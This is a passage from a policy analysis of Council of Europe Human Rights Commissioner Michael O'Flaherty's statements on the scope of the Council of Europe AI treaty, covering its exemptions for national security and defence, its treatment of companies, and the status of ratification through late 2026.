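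A draft Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights, on which states commented in early 2025, listed national security as an exempted area alongside defence and research. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025), Czechia objected that this might give the "false impression" that authorities had "a free hand". It proposed adding a sentence to remind readers that security activities must comply with international law, particularly the ECHR.

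The Council of Europe has since adopted the handbook. ECNL, which helped shape it through CINGO, describes it as the only policy framework so far to explain how existing human rights protections apply to AI used for national security. It covers intelligence, identification and counter-terrorism, so it could help the service in the railway station work out what the ECHR requires, but it cannot impose the duties from which Article 3(2) exempts the service.

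## O'Flaherty's position since the treaty was adopted

Michael O'Flaherty took office too late to ask the negotiators for a different text. Most of his statements concern AI law in general, and he often discusses the EU's AI Act and the treaty together, so it matters which law each statement is about.

### Which law he criticised, October 2024 to May 2025

In October 2024, O'Flaherty spoke about the AI Act at a law conference in Dublin. The Irish Times reported that he called it "good as far as it goes" but wanted gaps addressed, including those in the private, security and defence sectors. The treaty has gaps in the same areas, but his comments were about the Act. It is unclear what gap he saw in the private sector, since many of the Act's duties fall on companies.

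A month later he compared the two laws at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He told Walsh (2024), in *AI could transform our world but has enormous risks*, that the AI Act was an important precedent but that it was "way too early" to judge it. He described the treaty as "a totally different kind of instrument", which commits states to put human rights at the heart of their oversight of AI. Walsh quotes no remarks from him on the scope of either law.

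In *Human rights oversight of artificial intelligence*, a speech at the Irish embassy in Paris on 30 January 2025, O'Flaherty criticised the treaty's scope. He wanted laws on AI to be "comprehensive and loophole free", and he assessed the treaty and the EU's AI Act together. He thought both defined AI broadly enough, using a definition borrowed from the OECD, and probably covered a wide enough range of harms, including the loss of welfare benefits through a faulty algorithm, which French organisations were then challenging in court. But he thought the rules should apply "equally" to the private and public sectors, and the new laws covered companies only partially. He also regretted that both laws left out most of the security and defence sectors.

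This is a stricter standard for companies than Mijatović set in her statement of March 2024, in which she asked for protection against violations by both the public and private sectors but not for equal rules. O'Flaherty also regretted the security exclusions themselves, whereas Mijatović had set a condition for them.

O'Flaherty gives less legal argument for a wide scope than Mijatović did. His main premise is that states must protect people wherever there is a risk to them. If so, it should not matter whether the risk comes from a company or an army. But states have this duty with or without the treaty, so, as with Mijatović's argument, it does not follow that the treaty has to cover a particular sector. He also pointed out in Paris that human rights law is rarely absolute, as the restrictions during the pandemic showed. He could have used this point to argue against a complete exemption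 for security work, but he did not.

O'Flaherty's *Tech regulation and innovation should go hand in hand* (2025), a speech to a conference on internet governance in Strasbourg on 12 May 2025, makes six proposals, the first of which is to get the treaty ratified. He also praised the treaty for leaving states "a wide margin" in how they implement its principles, which he thought promoted innovation. This praise is in slight tension with his Paris speech, because the same flexibility lets states choose a looser approach to companies. His sixth proposal was to continue developing regulation, which he said "is not finished". He suspected that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would require additions to the current models of regulation.

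### The expert consultation of May 2025

On 27 and 28 May 2025, O'Flaherty chaired a meeting of experts in Paris and online. *The human line* (2025), dated 20 October, is the Council of Europe's published record of the meeting. Six of the twelve outside participants came from universities. Others worked for Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the Holy See. No listed participant represented a defence ministry, an intelligence service or a campaign group. O'Flaherty consulted civil society separately in November.

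The first day dealt with the risks of new AI technology and the second with how to govern it. On the second day, the participants concluded that Europe's current regulatory framework "is sufficient to address the risks to human rights posed by emerging AI technologies". They had discussed research suggesting that the main difficulty was now interpreting and applying rules rather than writing them. Many companies, for example, did not report any systematic measures to reduce the risks of their AI. The participants also considered Europe's existing instruments robust enough for any technology that might count as artificial general intelligence.

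The group was much less satisfied with military and security uses. According to the report, the law already requires human oversight, but in military operations the people in charge sometimes trust the system more than their own judgement, so decisions that lead to physical harm may go unchallenged. The group wanted supervisors to have the moral judgement and the ability to challenge a system, and saw a growing need to press policymakers for "clear guardrails" on high-risk uses in both sectors. The report does not mention that the treaty exempts these sectors or specify whether the guardrails should come from a new treaty, national law or military rules.

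### What he told ministers and parliamentarians

In his *Exchange of views with the Committee of Ministers* (2025) on 18 November, O'Flaherty reported strong agreement in his consultations that the treaty was "an excellent instrument". But he said it was "sitting on the shelf" because no state had ratified it and too few had signed. He added that treaties and regulation on AI "largely exclude security and military applications". He called this exclusion a matter of enormous concern, given the drones over Ukraine, but conceded that it was beyond his remit. He may have been thinking of the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes national defence.

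He gave his most complete account of good AI regulation at Westminster on 15 December 2025, to a conference of parliamentarians from the UK and the Parliamentary Assembly. O'Flaherty's *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out seven elements of effective oversight, most of them with a frank assessment of progress:

| Element | What he wanted | How he rated progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
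| Scope | A wide definition of AI; coverage of the public and private sectors and of security and military contexts | From "more or less achieved" to "bad" |
| Breadth of risk | Attention to every human right that AI can affect | Patchy |
| Testing | Checks on human rights compliance throughout a system's life | "Very difficult" for states and industry |
| Regulators | Strong mandates, enough money and the right expertise | Very uneven across Europe |
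| Remedies | Public awareness of remedies and real access to them | Patchy |
| Human control | Supervisors who treat AI as equipment, not as a friend | No rating, but praise for UN commitments |
| Transparency | Enough access to algorithms to oversee them | No rating, but criticism of industry resistance |

O'Flaherty recommended testing AI systems with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how they affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He also suggested bringing in national human rights institutions to help regulators that lack expertise, as Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark had done.

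O'Flaherty discussed scope first and set out three requirements for regulation. It needs a wide definition of AI, which "we more or less achieved". It has to cover the public and private sectors, and "we are not so good at that". It also has to include security and military contexts, and "we are bad at that".

O'Flaherty said "we" when he had just discussed the treaty, the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act and several national initiatives, and he drew his seven elements from all of them. He therefore did not call the treaty bad, although its exemptions for national security and defence fit his description. He called the treaty itself groundbreaking and said that it "comes to nothing until it is ratified".

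### "Sufficient" in October and "bad" in December

The conclusion that Europe's rules were sufficient appeared only eight weeks before the Westminster speech. A framework hardly seems sufficient if it poorly covers the uses of AI most likely to kill people.

The simplest explanation is that the conclusion was not his. The report describes itself as a "chairperson's summary" of a meeting, and a chair can record a group's conclusion without agreeing with it. Fifteen days before the meeting, he had said publicly that he suspected artificial general intelligence would require additional regulation, while the report considers the current instruments robust enough. The experts might have changed his mind, but the report doesn't indicate that they did.

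This explanation is less convincing for the main conclusion, because O'Flaherty endorsed a very similar view. In the Council of Europe's announcement of *The human line* (2025), he called the regulatory framework "robust", named both the treaty and the AI Act, and said the immediate challenge was implementation. He also said that the group's conclusions gave "a clear mandate for action".

The two positions are easier to reconcile if they address different questions. The report's conclusion is about whether the rules can cope with emerging technologies such as chatbots and AI agents, while the Westminster criticism is about whether the rules apply at all to military and intelligence uses. O'Flaherty had already separated these questions in Paris, where he thought the laws probably covered enough kinds of harm but found the exclusion of whole sectors problematic.

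The experts cannot have meant that Europe needed no more rules, because they wanted the military guardrails, clear rules on how AI providers help users interpret content, and a liability framework for harm caused by general-purpose AI in sensitive areas.

Quoting "sufficient" as O'Flaherty's verdict on the treaty's scope would be wrong. His view of the scope has not changed since January 2025, and "robust" is consistent with it if he meant the rules where they apply. But he did not include that qualification in the announcement, and a government that wants to keep its intelligence service outside the treaty could quote him in support.

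### The annual report and the statement of November 2026

O'Flaherty's office does not give scope much prominence. Section 2.2.2 of his *Annual Activity Report 2025*, dated 22 April 2026, covers his work on AI. It lists the two consultations, the speeches in Paris, Strasbourg and London, a talk to Europol's data protection network on AI in policing, and a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the European Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act.

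The section mentions his call for swift ratification but not his criticism of how the new laws treat companies, security or defence. The entry on the Paris speech covers the need to keep human rights central, and the one on Westminster the need for "smart oversight". These are short summaries, so the omission may mean little, but they suggest that he was campaigning for ratification and merely commenting on scope.

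He returned to military AI on 13 November 2026 in the Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026), which opens with an imagined world where algorithms turn the selection of military targets into a "factory". He called for regulation of the military use of AI, according to *Európa Tanács* (Ancsy, 2026), a Hungarian news report based on agency copy. He warned that armed forces already use weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and that such systems are often opaque and unpredictable. He accepted that responsible use could help protect civilians, but said people must keep meaningful control over the use of force and remain accountable for it.

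The statement came three days before governments met in Geneva to discuss opening negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons, and O'Flaherty urged them to take the opportunity. As Ancsy reports it, he did not ask for changes to the Council of Europe's treaty. Pursuing a weapons treaty through the UN is probably more realistic, since the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence and the UN has no such limit. However, a weapons treaty would not cover an intelligence service that scans faces in a railway station. O'Flaherty usually mentions security and the military together, but he has suggested a specific forum only for addressing military uses.

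### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

Albania signed the treaty on 15 June 2026, which the Council of Europe (2026) counted as the 21st signature. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and North Macedonia had also signed since O'Flaherty complained to ministers about the lack of signatures. The Dutch government's database entry for the treaty still listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, and the other six are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

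The treaty is not in force because only the EU has ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It will then enter into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If all four ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

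The three Council of Europe member states that must ratify the treaty before it enters into force will probably have to come from outside the EU, since the EU joined without its member states. Of the 19 countries outside the EU, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed, and none of the other 15 has ratified.

### Urging ratification of a treaty with gaps

O'Flaherty wants states to ratify a treaty that falls short of his own standards on companies, security and defence. One can object that ratification rewards governments for a weak text. Governments that join can claim to have dealt with AI and human rights, and the exemptions may become the model for later laws. This worry is plausible, since he has criticised the same kind of exclusion in the AI Act.

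Still, the objection is weaker because ratification takes nothing away, since the treaty leaves existing human rights obligations in place. Without ratification, the police who use face recognition in the station have no duties under the treaty either. The adopted text is also no longer open for negotiation, so the alternative for the next few years is most likely no treaty in force rather than a better one. The treaty provides for a conference of its parties that can consider amendments, but the conference cannot do its work until there are enough parties.

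Two policy studies reach similarly mixed conclusions. ENSURED (2025), a European research project on global governance, expects the compromises on scope to make the treaty less effective but says they opened it to more countries. It thinks the treaty's future value depends partly on ratification beyond Europe. The compromises have not yet led to such ratification. GPPi (2026), a think tank in Berlin, calls the treaty imperfect but "a solid foundation".

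Calling for ratification is therefore consistent with O'Flaherty's criticism, provided that he keeps making both points. States can narrow both gaps without amending the treaty by declaring, as Norway did, that they will apply its main chapters to companies, and by choosing to apply it to their national security work. In the Strasbourg speech, before the Committee of Ministers and at Westminster, he asked governments to ratify the treaty but did not ask them to take either step.
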